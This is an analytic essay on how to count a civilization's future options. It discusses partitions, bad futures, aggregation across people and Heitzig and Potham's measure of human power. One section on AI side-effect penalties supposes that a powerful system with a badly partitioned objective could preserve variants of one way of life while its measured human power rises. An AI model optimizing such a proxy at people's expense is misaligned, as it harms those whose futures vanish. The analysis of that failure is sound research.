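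We now split D1 into two versions, with spring and autumn elections. If the council can choose the season, it can bring about any of three outcomes with certainty, and both measures rise to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

If a coin toss settles the season, the measures give different results. When the council picks M and D1 equally often, M occurs half the time and each season a quarter of the time, so the outcome has 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Once the action is known, 1 bit remains if it was D1 and none if it was M, an average of 0.5 bits. Empowerment is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit, as it was before the split. In Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, M contributes 1 and each season contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, so the council's power falls to log₂ 1.5, about 0.58 bits.

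Heitzig and Potham prove a result that explains the gap. With ζ = 2, their measure is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts the leftover uncertainty H(s′ | a) a second time. In this example the two are equal. The council's penalized score is highest when it chooses D1 a third of the time, at about 0.92 − 0.33, or 0.58 after rounding. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry: someone who can choose any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, and someone who gets one of the k at random has −log₂ k.

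Empowerment stays the same whether or not our description of the future includes where a falling leaf lands, provided that the landing place depends on chance in the same way whatever anyone does. A plain count and Carter's grid lack this property, as does Heitzig and Potham's formula if every separate outcome is a goal. If we divide M and D1 each into a thousand equally likely versions that differ only by accident, the council can reach each of the two thousand goals with a probability of only 1/1,000. Its power then falls from 1 bit to about −9, although its position has not changed.

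In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) warn in a footnote that goals consisting of single states "would not behave well under world model refinements". They therefore use sets of states as goals, so that "a democracy, whichever the season" can be one goal.

| How we divide D1 | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham, every outcome a goal | Heitzig and Potham, only M and D1 as goals |
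|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Into seasons the council can choose | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Into seasons a coin toss settles | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 1 bit |

The last column is stable because somebody has decided that election seasons don't matter. If we add each season as a goal alongside M and D1, the result for the coin toss becomes log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits.

In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that a separate list of goals invites distortion and manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variants than others. The version in their appendix avoids a separate list by making every possible state a goal. But these are the single-state goals warned about in the footnote, and designers still have to decide what counts as a state. In the conclusion, Heitzig and Potham include the granularity of the system's world model and the choice of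 goals among the things that could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and wishful thinking. They want independent testers to look for such failures.

Their 2025 experiment was too simple for this to be a problem. They trained a robot in a small world of square cells, where a locked door separated a simulated person from the cell she wanted to reach. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. That is impressive, but the designers had already chosen how to divide the space into cells. If they had made the space behind the door one large cell, unlocking the door would have added only one possible goal, regardless of the size of that space.

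Empowerment has a similar problem, because it ignores accidents but counts every difference the chooser controls. A council that can dye the national flag any of 1,024 shades has 10 bits of empowerment from the flag, while a council that can choose only between democracy and dictatorship has 1 bit. Whether the first council has ten times as much control depends on whether the modeller includes the flag's shade among the variables. In a detailed deterministic model, even where leaves fall can count, because every small movement eventually changes it. An agent can therefore get a high score for differences it could never have aimed at.

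Heitzig and Potham's measure is better in this respect, because it depends on what people can achieve when they try, given their limitations. They work out how many options a system should offer a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, two options give her about 0.7 bits of power and eight give her 1.34, the maximum. A hundred give her about −0.5, because she so rarely gets the one she wants. Human error limits how much anyone gains from finer choices, and psychologists could estimate that limit without judging what is good. But it would tell us only how many differences people can handle, and we would still have to choose which ones to offer as options.

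### Differences that could justify a preference

We might instead count two futures as different when someone could have a reason to care which one happens. The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule of this kind in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to solve a problem about rational choice.

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the climb and stay at home. His preferences seem to form a circle, which violates transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, so he has four options and his preferences don't form a circle.

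If anyone can divide outcomes in this way whenever they like, transitivity rules out no preferences. Broome therefore holds that we should treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can count a fourth option if cowardice gives him a reason to prefer one afternoon at home to the other, but not merely because the two afternoons fell on different dates.

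Broome's rule resembles the one that Basteck and Lojkine use for the red and blue cars, but it depends on which preferences are rational rather than on which ones a model allows. This makes his rule evaluative. If people can rationally prefer one outcome to another whenever the two differ at all, then futures that differ by a single fallen leaf count as separate, and the count is useless. If rationality sometimes requires indifference, we can count those futures as one, but only because we have judged that nobody has good reason to care about the leaf.

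The judgment is modest. The traditionalist and the space enthusiast can agree that a reasonable person might prefer D1 to T, or T to D1, and that no reasonable person would choose between futures by the position of a leaf. A partition based on such agreement could be fairly impartial, though not value-free.

They are less likely to agree about cases in between. The traditionalist may see forty forms of worship as forty different futures, while the enthusiast thinks they differ no more than forty colours of car. If we merge these futures, we side with the enthusiast. If we count every difference that either of them has reason to care about, the tradition with the finest distinctions gets the most futures, and preserving its variants will account for most of the total.

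Broome's rule may also fail to produce a partition. Suppose a series of democracies has parliaments ranging from 300 seats to 600, each one seat larger than the last. If nobody could have a reason to care about a single seat, each democracy is the same future as its neighbour, and by a chain of 300 steps the smallest parliament is the same as the largest. But people can have reasons to prefer a much larger parliament, which would make those two futures different. Broome could say that each seat gives a very slight reason for a preference, but then the series contains 301 separate futures. The obvious solution is to let futures be more or less similar, but that means giving up simple counting.

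Maurice's defence raises a further difficulty. Suppose we add the confederation C to Plan A. Normally the enlarged menu would contain the old one and so leave at least as much choice. But if choosing D1 after rejecting a confederation is a different future from choosing D1 when no confederation was available, the two menus may have nothing in common. If we describe every future by what people turned down to get it, no menu contains a different menu, so this rule, the least disputed one for comparing menus, never applies. MacAskill's outcomes are whole histories, which are detailed enough to cause this problem. For one menu to contain another, we have to leave out some differences between futures that people might reasonably care about.

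### Choosing the level of description

In his 1980 article *Description as Choice*, Sen argued that describing something always involves selection. An observer could make any number of true statements about a society and picks those that seem relevant. Truth limits the choice, but one accurate description can still be better than another for some purpose.

The purpose need not be moral. A historian of music and a historian of voting would divide the same century differently, and neither would have to say which parts of it were good, so not every partition contains a judgment about what is good. A scholar who counts voting systems because she studies them has a purpose, and her count can still be value-free in Carter's sense. But if someone uses her count to decide what a civilization should keep open, the relevant distinctions have to be those that bear on what people might have reason to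 want, and leaving out the music historian's distinctions needs a justification.

Greaves faces a similar choice in considering whether to define existential catastrophe by objective chances. If the laws of microphysics are deterministic, the actual future always has a probability of 1, and no event can change that. A microphysical count would then likewise give every civilization exactly one option. But we can still say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and that the Cuban Missile Crisis carried a real risk of nuclear war, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These chances belong to higher-level theories such as folk physics and political science. There are many such theories, so Greaves asks which level of description is privileged, and why.

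She sees three possible answers. One level might be privileged for the purpose at hand, the idea of catastrophe might be relative to a level, or we might give up objective chances and use probabilities based on evidence. She considers each of the first two plausible but undeveloped. She leans towards evidence-based probabilities because making catastrophe relative to a level makes the definition "unhelpfully complicated", though she allows that others might not mind.

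People who count options cannot solve this problem as she does, because evidence about how likely a future is does not establish whether it is one future or several. They can accept that the count depends on the level of description, and report one count for constitutions and another for political systems. That would be honest, and enough for many purposes. But Plan A has a higher count than Plan B at the first level and a lower one at the second, so anyone choosing between them still has to say which level matters.

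Greaves also describes a case that shows how a purpose can shape a definition without appearing in it. A sadist creates so many tortured people in this century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. He then dies and life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as from human extinction, so by a definition based on expected value it is an existential catastrophe. But nobody seriously expects this to happen, and writers who want to focus on realistic dangers might add the condition that the loss be permanent. "Permanent" is a purely descriptive word, but they would have added it because of a judgment about which cases deserve attention. The same word appears in Plan A's "permanent dictatorship", where it excludes dictatorships that people eventually overthrow.

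### How regrouping affects people's judgments

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend on how the possibilities are grouped. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked one group how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and another group how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, and an equal split gives Sunday a probability of 1/2. The second suggests seven possible days, and an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. Across four studies, people's answers leaned towards whichever fraction the wording suggested.

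Fox and Robert Clemen followed this in 2005 with five studies of the methods professional analysts use to get probabilities from people. They found the same bias with separate events and with ranges of a continuous quantity. They argue that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

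The effect extends to choices. Also in 2005, Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb reported, across six studies, that regrouping the same options changed how participants allocated money to beneficiaries, spread consumption over time, and chose from a menu. The effect was weaker among people with more experience telling the options apart and among those with stronger preferences.

These experiments concern forecasts and allocations, so they do not show directly how people would count a civilization's options, but they matter to anyone who asks others to judge a list of futures. Three of the seven futures in Plans A and B are democracies. A panel asked how likely later generations are to favour some form of democracy would start near 3/7 if it saw the full list, and near 1/5 if the organizers had merged the three democracies into one. Since knowledge reduces the bias, we should expect it to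 be strong for the distant future, about which even experts know little. Organizers could reduce the risk by showing different groupings to different panels and publishing all the answers.

### The same problem in AI safety

AI researchers ran into partition dependence when they tried to stop agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid, such as smashing a vase while carrying a box across a room. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty based on "relative reachability". It compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached if it had done nothing, and penalizes the agent according to the average reduction in reachability over all states.

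An average over states depends on how the designer lists them. Suppose there are ten states, and one route across the room makes two of them unreachable while another makes three others unreachable. The penalties are the fractions of states lost, 0.2 and 0.3, so the agent prefers the first route. If the designer divides each of the two states lost on the first route into ten variants, there are 28 states. The first route now loses 20 of them and the second still loses 3, so the penalties become 0.71 and 0.11, and the agent prefers the second route. Krakovna and colleagues recognized that people care more about reaching some states than others, and suggested weights that a system might learn from human feedback.

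In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed "attainable utility preservation", which uses goals instead of states and penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Later that year, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. To generate the goal, they had a neural network compress images of the game into a single number, so the agent was sensitive only to changes that affected that number. This suggests that a crude way of telling futures apart can work well in practice, at least in a game whose designers can check the results against their own idea of damage.

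Heitzig and Potham continue this line of research with a measure of capability that they describe as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They say the main fault of the earlier measures was to look at what the agent could still do instead of what people could. Measuring what people can do protects them directly, but it also makes the choice of partition more important. Under the earlier measures, a bad list of states or goals might lead an agent to break a vase. Under theirs, it could lead a powerful system to preserve thousands of variants of one way of life and let another disappear, while its measure of human power went up.

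## Whether undesirable futures count

People who agree on how to divide the future into kinds may still disagree about whether to count every kind. Plan A leads Plan B in the plain count only because the count includes the permanent dictatorship, T, so anyone who compares the plans has to decide whether the power to bring about a terrible future is part of optionality.

### Bad, awful and dismal

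Sen gave the best-known argument against treating good and bad options alike. In Foster's wording, one menu has the options "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another has "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Simply counting options ranks the two menus equal. Sen thought the second menu gives less freedom, because he cared about people's freedom to live as they would choose.

This shows less about T than it seems to, because Sen replaces good options with bad ones, whereas Plan A adds a bad one to four others that people might want. Someone could agree with Sen and still think that adding "dismal" to the three good options leaves freedom unchanged, or even increases it. Foster works out one such position. If the chooser's preferences, however they turn out, will rank every good option above every bad one, then a menu with any good option ranks above a menu with none. Bad options don't affect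 the rank of a menu that has a good one. They still matter on a menu with nothing better, because the chooser may turn out to find "awful" less bad than "dismal", or the reverse.

In their 1971 article *Being Free to Act, and Being a Free Man*, the philosophers Stanley Benn and William Weinstein argued that we can sensibly discuss whether a person is free to do something only if she might reasonably choose it. They thought it odd to call someone free to do what nobody has reason to do, such as cutting off her own ears.

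A simpler explanation for the oddness is that nobody wants to be told that people are free to cut off their ears, so we seldom say it, though it can still be true. If a government posted guards to stop people from doing it, we would naturally say they had lost that freedom. T is also a poor match for the example, because some people have reasons to want a dictatorship, including the future dictator and followers who expect order or privileges. To exclude T on Benn and Weinstein's grounds, we would have to call those reasons bad, which is a judgment about what is good.

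### The value of refusing

Someone who wants T to count can argue that being able to turn down a bad option is valuable. Hurka argues that a person with ten options is responsible for nine refusals. His argument rests on an ideal of agency, in which it is good in itself for people to make an impact on the world and determine facts about it. He also discusses the objection that refusing trivial options seems worthless, since they do not affect the goals around which people organize their lives. But Gustafsson points out that triviality cannot explain the case of an employee whose boss lets her take any lower salary. A large pay cut would change her life, yet having that option to turn down gives her nothing of value.

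Costella reaches a similar conclusion about self-expression. Bob would rather live a fulfilling life than be beaten to death, and nothing he cares about favours the beating, so turning it down expresses nothing beyond what he already expresses by choosing to live. She admits a partial exception, in which Chris prefers noodles with tofu to steak in every respect but can take a stand by refusing steak because he lives in a society of meat-eaters. If nobody liked meat, the option of steak would probably add nothing to what he could express.

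By her test, T might contribute more than the steak does. Many citizens care about order as well as liberty, and a dictatorship might provide more order. For them T is not worse in every respect, so rejecting it expresses how they weigh order against liberty. A future of universal agony would serve none of their concerns, so the power to reject it would add nothing.

Cote argues that a choice is meaningful only if the alternatives were good enough that other people could have held you responsible for choosing them. Taking someone on a romantic trip shows no love if a gunman forced you to do it, but it does if you could have gone fishing with friends instead. For a civilization, choosing D1 when the only alternative was a permanent dictatorship resembles the trip at gunpoint. Choosing it over the confederation or the agrarian world would express much more. The value of refusing is therefore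 a reason to keep several decent futures open, but only a weak reason to keep a terrible one.

Moral credit is a reason for counting undesirable futures that is harder to dismiss. A state that could conquer its neighbours but chooses not to deserves credit that a state without an army does not. But the neighbours bear the risk that it will change its mind, and they would reasonably prefer it to have less power, even if it then deserved less credit.

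### Who selects from the menu

The risk a bad option brings depends on who selects from the menu, and how. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) explain why, when x is better than y, having both might be worse than having x alone, just as good, or better. If a random device makes the choice, having both is worse, because y may come up. If a person chooses and cares only about the result, having both is just as good, because she will take x anyway. If she also values freedom of choice, or may come to prefer y before she has to choose, having both is better.

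They also discuss options that come about together, such as candidates who all join a committee, where an undesirable candidate makes the committee worse. Something similar could happen to a civilization that spread across many worlds, each with its own political system. The dictatorship would no longer be an option that everyone could decline, because it would exist alongside the democracies, with people living in it.

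Foster shows what the usual measures assume by considering two cases in which the person doesn't choose from her own menu. If an option is drawn at random, adding one of below-average value lowers the value she can expect. If a mortal enemy picks, she gets the worst option on the menu, so extra options can only hurt her. The economist Walter Bossert made a related criticism of Pattanaik and Xu's count. As Foster reports it, their model assumes that people fully control their choices and that an undesirable option has no chance of coming about by accident.

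Even a small chance of error can matter a great deal. Suppose a menu has one good future, worth 1, and one catastrophe, worth −100. The people choosing want the good future but have a 0.5% chance of ending up with the catastrophe by mistake. The expected value of the menu is

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495.

If the catastrophe had not been possible, the menu would have been worth 1.

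| Who or what selects | Expected value with the catastrophe on the menu |
|---|---|
| A well-meaning chooser who never errs | 1 |
| A well-meaning chooser who errs 0.5% of the time | 0.495 |
| A fair coin | −49.5 |
| An enemy | −100 |

The menu becomes worse than nothing once the chance of error passes 1 in 101, or just under 1%. A civilization might also face the risk repeatedly. An independent 0.5% chance of the catastrophe each year adds up to about a 39% chance within a century. The calculation is the same whether the danger is a technical accident or a hostile group that seizes control and chooses the worst option.

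People could remove the catastrophe from the menu, or they could make errors rarer. If they cut the chance of an error to 0.05%, the menu is worth about 0.95 and still has both options. Making errors rarer may be the better policy when the only way to remove an option is to set up an authority powerful enough to suppress it.

Engineers and historians can help estimate the chance of error without judging which futures are good, but the figure of −100 is a value judgment. Someone who puts the catastrophe at −1 gets an expected value of 0.99 and sees little reason to worry. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires no such judgment, so it does not distinguish a mistake that leaves someone in her second-favourite future from one that leaves her in a catastrophe.

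Barberà and colleagues describe two extreme rules for cases where nobody can estimate the chance of error. A complete pessimist values a menu by its worst option, which makes Plan A no better than T alone. A complete optimist values it by its best option and ignores T. Both rules depend on an attitude to risk as well as a ranking of the futures.

Even so, T may add a choice. Someone who uses the plain count can accept every figure in the table and say that the catastrophe gives people one more option but makes their situation worse. That position is consistent, but it means giving up the idea that more optionality is always better.

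### Zero, negative weights and thresholds

A single measure can take account of T's badness in several ways. In the table, every future except T has a weight of 1.

| How the measure treats bad futures | Plan A | Plan B | Which leaves more | Judgment about the futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them fully | 5 | 4 | A | None |
| Gives T zero weight | 4 | 4 | Neither | T is bad enough to add nothing |
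| Gives T a weight of −1 | 3 | 4 | B | T is as bad as another future is good |
| Excludes futures below a low threshold | 4 | 4 | Neither | Only T is unacceptable |
| Excludes futures below a higher threshold | 4 | 3 | A | T and the agrarian world G are both unacceptable |

Zero weight looks like a natural compromise. It follows from two of Gustafsson's conditions: clearly inferior options never improve freedom of choice, and extra options never make it worse. This is compatible with the example about errors because his conditions concern the value of the choice itself, not everything that might follow from it. The conditions apply only if every rational person must prefer some other available future to T, which is a strong claim about futures that differ in many ways.

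A negative weight accounts for the danger more fully but violates the containment rule. With T at −1, Plan A scores 3, yet the same plan without T scores 4. In the table, any negative weight puts Plan B ahead because the other futures tie, but in other cases the size of the weight matters. If Plan A gained another good future, it would lead with T at −0.5 and trail with T at −2. Anyone who can justify such precise weights is close to calculating expected value, and might do better to describe the measure that way.

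Thresholds need less detail. Jones and Sugden proposed one that Cote examines closely. An option counts only if a reasonable person in the chooser's position might prefer it to the alternatives, whatever we know about the chooser's own tastes. Pattanaik and Xu later built a ranking on this idea, counting only options that such a person might put first. Cote sees the appeal and compares the excluded options to Monopoly money, which nobody would include in their income.

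This test can lower a plan's count when the plan gains an option, because it compares each option with the others available. Suppose T fails the test and the other futures pass, so the plans tie at four. An invention then makes a new future possible under Plan A, one that every reasonable person would prefer to all the others. The four futures that used to pass now fail, and Plan A's count falls to one. By this measure, Plan A now leaves much less choice than Plan B, even though it has lost no futures and gained a better one.

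Cote avoids this result with a threshold that does not depend on the other options. An option passes if a person who could have taken it can always fairly be held responsible for what she did instead. For example, we might excuse a white lie if the alternative was a broken arm, but we would excuse nothing if the alternative was an all-expenses-paid holiday in New Zealand. This standard relies on a society's shared practices of praise and blame, so people may agree on it more easily than on a full ranking of options. It still depends on values, and a civilization would have to decide whose practices to use.

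Cote's simplest ranking based on this threshold orders menus by how many options pass and breaks ties by the total number of options. (At the first step, a menu where no option passes ties with a menu where one does.) If only T fails, the two plans tie at four, and Plan A wins the tiebreak by five to four because it includes the dictatorship. This surprising result follows from a principle Cote finds plausible, that a second option always brings some freedom of choice, even if it is a poor one.

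Cote still keeps the quality of options out of the amount of freedom, because people disagree about whether more freedom is better than less, and a measure that counted only good options would settle that dispute by definition. Likewise, if the designers of an optionality measure leave out every future they consider bad, they cannot use the measure as independent evidence that keeping options open is good.

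### Futures that end later choice

It may be possible to exclude T without judging how pleasant or just it would be, because a permanent dictatorship ends later choice, as extinction does. Someone who wants to keep options open could therefore refuse, on grounds of consistency, to count futures that close off all others. Excluding them would suit an intermediate stage like MacAskill's viatopia, from which people are supposed to go on choosing.

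Consistency alone is not enough to reach that conclusion. Suppose each of the other futures lets the next generation choose among four further paths, while T leaves only one. If we count complete paths, Plan A has 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 and Plan B has 4 × 4 = 16. T adds fewer paths than a democracy would, but Plan A still ranks higher. The ranking changes if we count the paths left after the first decision. A future drawn at random from Plan A leaves an average of 17/5 = 3.4 paths, against 4 for Plan B, and in the worst case Plan A leaves one. These figures are a reason to fear T only if the people making the first decision might pick it by mistake or against the interests of those who come later.

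A rule that excluded all permanent futures would also exclude good ones. If the founders of D1 wrote a constitution that protected free elections and could never be amended, they would close off the dictatorship, the agrarian world and much else. Most people who want to exclude T would not want to exclude this democracy. They could distinguish the two by pointing out that the democracy's citizens still choose their governments, their work and their beliefs, but the dictator also keeps making choices, so the distinction depends on which choices matter and who makes them.

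The rule also counts many terrible futures. A world of recurring famine and war, in which people could always change course but never managed to, would count in full. If the rule excluded only futures that are certain to end choice, a dictatorship with a small chance of collapse would also count in full.

The rule is value-free in the sense that an observer could apply it without judging whether any future is good, provided that someone had defined "later choice" precisely. But adopting the rule requires judging that later choice is worth protecting, and that judgment favours some people's values over others'. If a traditionalist hopes that her descendants will settle permanently into the right way of life, the rule would not count the future she most wants. She might accept the rule as a precaution while people are unsure what is right, but she would have no reason to accept it as a neutral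 description of what they can still bring about.

### Futures people could recognize as their own

Under a recent test from the philosophy of prudence, which concerns how people should provide for their future selves, a future is worth keeping open only if the person could recognize it as her own and feasibly reach it. The test uses no general list of good and bad options. To recognize a future as her own, she must be able to place it under a broad value she already holds, such as love, service or excellence, but she need not want it now or know what it would be like. To reach it, she needs a realistic route, either under today's rules or under reforms that people could adopt without unreasonable burden. She also has to consider the burden of keeping the option open.

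Consider a lawyer of forty who values fine craftsmanship. She can recognize a life as a violin maker even if she has never held a chisel, and can reach it if a workshop will take adult apprentices. A career in Olympic gymnastics fits her admiration for excellence, but she started too late. A life devoted to cruelty is easy to reach but fits nothing she values, so she loses nothing by her own standards if it becomes impossible. The test excludes bad futures by using her values instead of a philosopher's. It is therefore value-laden, but fairly impartial, because it applies in the same way to people with very different values. (A cruel person could recognize the life of cruelty.)

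A civilization has no single set of values to use in the test. Suppose the traditionalist recognizes the three democracies, the confederation and the agrarian world, while the enthusiast for space settlement recognizes the three democracies and the polity shared with AIs. If a future counts only when both recognize it, Plan A has three futures and Plan B has one. If recognition by either is enough, the plans tie at four. Now add a citizen who values order above everything and can recognize T, the dictatorship. If one person's recognition is still enough, T counts and Plan A again leads five to four.

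The requirement of a feasible route carries over more easily. Whether a society could build a confederation, and what institutions it would need first, are largely questions of fact. But this requirement does not exclude T, which may be easier to reach than most of the futures people want.

The more serious obstacle is that a civilization's later members are different people from its current ones. Prudence may let a person ignore futures that are alien to her, because she is providing for a life that she can see as her own. But a medieval abbot might have been unable to see how a secular democracy served any value he held, and would have thought it no loss to close that future off for good. The people who came to want it centuries later would have borne the loss. A test based on what people today can recognize as valuable would therefore leave unprotected much of what Weiss hoped to protect.

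People can partly allow for this by supporting rules that let unfamiliar ways of life be tried before anyone knows whether they are worth having, as long as each trial has a review date and a way to stop. These terms would exclude a permanent dictatorship, but also a good future whose founders meant to make it permanent. People who wanted that future would have to accept a version that their descendants could undo.

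## Whose options are added up

Founders who adopt a constitution have different options from the descendants who must live under it, and a ruler has different options from his subjects. So far we have mostly counted options as if a civilization were a single chooser. If we list each person's options separately, we need a rule for combining the lists before we can say how many options the civilization has.

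### Two people and four rules

Suppose a society has only two members, Ruth and Sam. In state 1, Ruth has sixteen options and Sam has one. In state 2, each has three. All the options are decent, and nobody disputes how to tell them apart.

Suppose Ruth has 16 options and Sam has 1 in state 1, while each has 3 in state 2. Adding up their options gives 17 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. Measuring each person's options in bits and adding those gives 4 + 0 = 4 in state 1 and 1.585 + 1.585 = 3.17 in state 2. Counting the combinations they can produce between them, if neither gets in the other's way, gives 16 × 1 = 16 in state 1 and 3 × 3 = 9 in state 2. All three rules favour state 1, where Sam has no choice.

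Heitzig and Potham combine people differently. If I is a person's power in bits, their measure for a population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure protects the weak. When every option is certain and ξ = 1, a person with k options simply contributes 1/k to the sum. The minus sign makes a large sum bad, so the people with the fewest options pull P down most. In state 1 the sum is 1/16 + 1, and P is about −0.09. In state 2 it is 1/3 + 1/3, and P is about 0.58. State 2 is now ahead, and no number of extra options for Ruth could change that, because Sam's contribution of 1 in state 1 already exceeds the whole sum in state 2.

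| Rule | State 1 (16 and 1) | State 2 (3 and 3) | State 2 plus a third person with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total options | 17 | 6 | 9 |
| Total bits | 4 | 3.17 | 4.75 |
| Joint combinations | 16 | 9 | 27 |
| P, with ξ = 1 | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0 |

### What the axioms rule out

Heitzig and Potham derive P from axioms modelled on those of welfare economics. P may depend only on how much power each person has. Anonymity between people means that swapping Ruth's and Sam's positions leaves P unchanged. P rises when anyone gains power, and people who have the same power in two situations do not affect how the situations compare. Adding someone with unlimited power does not change P, because the measure is meant to track disempowerment.

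Another axiom, which concerns delay, requires the ranking of situations to stay the same if everybody's capabilities shrink by the same factor. Measured in bits, this subtracts the same amount from each person, and the proof uses this to narrow the options to three kinds of sum. The first adds people's bits. The second adds 2^(ξI) for each person, which gives the total number of options when ξ = 1. The third is the sum in P. The rules that favoured Ruth's state are therefore closely related to Heitzig and Potham's measure, and a further condition is needed to exclude them.

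Either of two axioms rules out adding up people's options or bits. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Total bits stay the same after such a transfer, so they violate this axiom. Limited trade-offs requires that, between two equally powerful people, some losses to one be too great for any gain to the other to offset. Totals of options or bits violate it because they can grow without limit, so a large enough gain can always offset a loss. Both axioms express moral judgments. So does the earlier condition about people with unlimited power, which the totals also violate because adding such a person would raise them without limit. Anyone who keeps the totals has to reject all three conditions.

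The axioms do not fix ξ. In the example, state 1 ranks higher when ξ is below about 0.31, and state 2 ranks higher above that. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham recommended a value of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power, meaning the choice between her last two options. A corollary in the later paper shows that if everyone starts with one bit, no gains to k others can make up for reducing one person to zero, as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

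With ξ = 1, this protects Sam's last choice against gains to one other person, but not against gains to two. If three people have two options each, the sum is 3/2. Taking one of Sam's options and raising the other two people to five each lowers the sum to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so P rises. With ξ = 2 the protection holds against gains to three others, and with ξ = 3 against gains to seven. Protecting Sam against gains to everyone else in a world of eight billion would require a ξ of about 33, and the measure would then hardly respond to anyone but those with the fewest options. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much inequality aversion may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

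### Adding a person

The last column of the table shows a less obvious commitment. A third person with three options joins state 2, and nobody else loses anything. The three totals rise, but P falls from 0.58 to 0. Any newcomer with finite power adds to the sum and so lowers P. Even one with a hundred options would lower P to 0.56.

So all four rules imply a judgment about population size. Under the totals, a crowded world where each person has two options can score higher than a less populated one where each has hundreds. Under P, the less populated world scores higher, and its score would rise further if it had even fewer people. Removing Sam from the list in state 1 would raise P from −0.09 to 4.

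Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the effect, since two people with three options each would then score the same as three people with three options each. But adding someone with unlimited power would raise the score, which violates the axioms. A designer who wants P not to depend on population size has to give up one of the conditions used to derive the formula.

Heitzig and Potham work with a fixed set of people, so the problem does not arise within their model. They write that in very large settings, population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties like those in welfare theory. Someone comparing plans for civilizations across centuries cannot take the list of people as given, as an AI system in a household can, because the plans will differ in how many people ever live.

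### Ten prisoners and one exit

All of these rules start from what each person can do while others behave as expected. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a case where this seems to miss something. Ten people are in a locked room, and each can reach a key, yet nobody leaves. Whoever uses a key can get out, but the door then closes for good on the other nine.

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* compares this prison with another in which all ten prisoners can walk out one after the other. In both prisons, each prisoner can either stay or go as long as the others stay put. Both therefore have a total of 20 options and 10 bits, and a P of about −2.32. But the group can bring about only eleven outcomes in Cohen's prison, since either everyone stays or one person leaves. In the other prison, any set of people can leave, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes.

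Cohen used the case to argue that workers under capitalism are collectively unfree even if nearly any one of them could rise out of the working class, because they could not all do so. *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (2009) finds at least three arguments in his work and holds that they fail at several crucial points. The logical point about the prison does not depend on his view of capitalism. It also applies under Plan B, where any one region might turn agrarian and buy its medicines from the rest, but they could not all do so.

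In elections, by contrast, voters can do more together than separately, as we saw with Plan B. Heitzig and Potham estimate a person's chance of attaining a goal by averaging over what everyone else might want. In an electorate of a thousand choosing among Plan B's four futures, a voter has about a one-in-four chance of getting whichever future she favours. With ζ = 2, her measured power is about −2 bits. If the ballot offered eight futures, it would be about −3 bits. So giving the electorate more options would lower every voter's measured power.

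In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest, as a remedy, measuring the collective power of every group, using collective goals, and building P from those figures. Ten prisoners form 1,023 groups, counting each individual as a group of one, and a thousand voters form about 10³⁰¹, so somebody would have to decide which groups matter.

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* gives what it calls the Selection Problem as one reason to count only individuals' freedom. A person belongs to many groups, such as a class, perhaps a church, and the set of people who share her surname, and it is hard to find a principle for deciding which of them should count. Counting only individuals avoids that decision. A skater's freedom to perform in a formation still counts, because she has that freedom as an individual, even though she needs the other skaters to use it. The essay also argues that freedom is valuable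 because it is valuable for individuals, and that liberals have good reason to distrust appeals to the freedom of a collective.

The essay keeps individual counting but changes what it counts. It draws on the republican tradition in philosophy, mainly Philip Pettit's work, which holds that people are less free when others have uncontrolled power over them, even if nobody uses it. In Cohen's prison, every prisoner can take away nearly all the options of the other nine. Each has some control over the others' power because she could leave first, but that would lock the others in forever. Once someone else has left, she can't undo it or hold him accountable. In the second prison nobody has such power, so each person there is freer.

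This explains the difference between the prisons without assigning options to groups. It also fits Plan A, where the official's 999 subjects keep only the options he allows them. But an auditor then has much more to judge, because she must decide how much to deduct for an option that somebody else could remove, and which checks are strong enough to cancel the deduction. A treaty, a court and a neighbour's good character all make interference less likely, but on the republican view good character does not count as a check.

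Another proposal counts an option only if everybody could use it at once. Under this rule, no prisoner is free to leave the first prison. The rule is simple, but it implies that nobody in a town of a thousand is free to eat at the town's only restaurant if it has forty seats. Requiring only that some smaller share of people could use the option together would avoid this result, but whoever applies the rule would have to choose the share.

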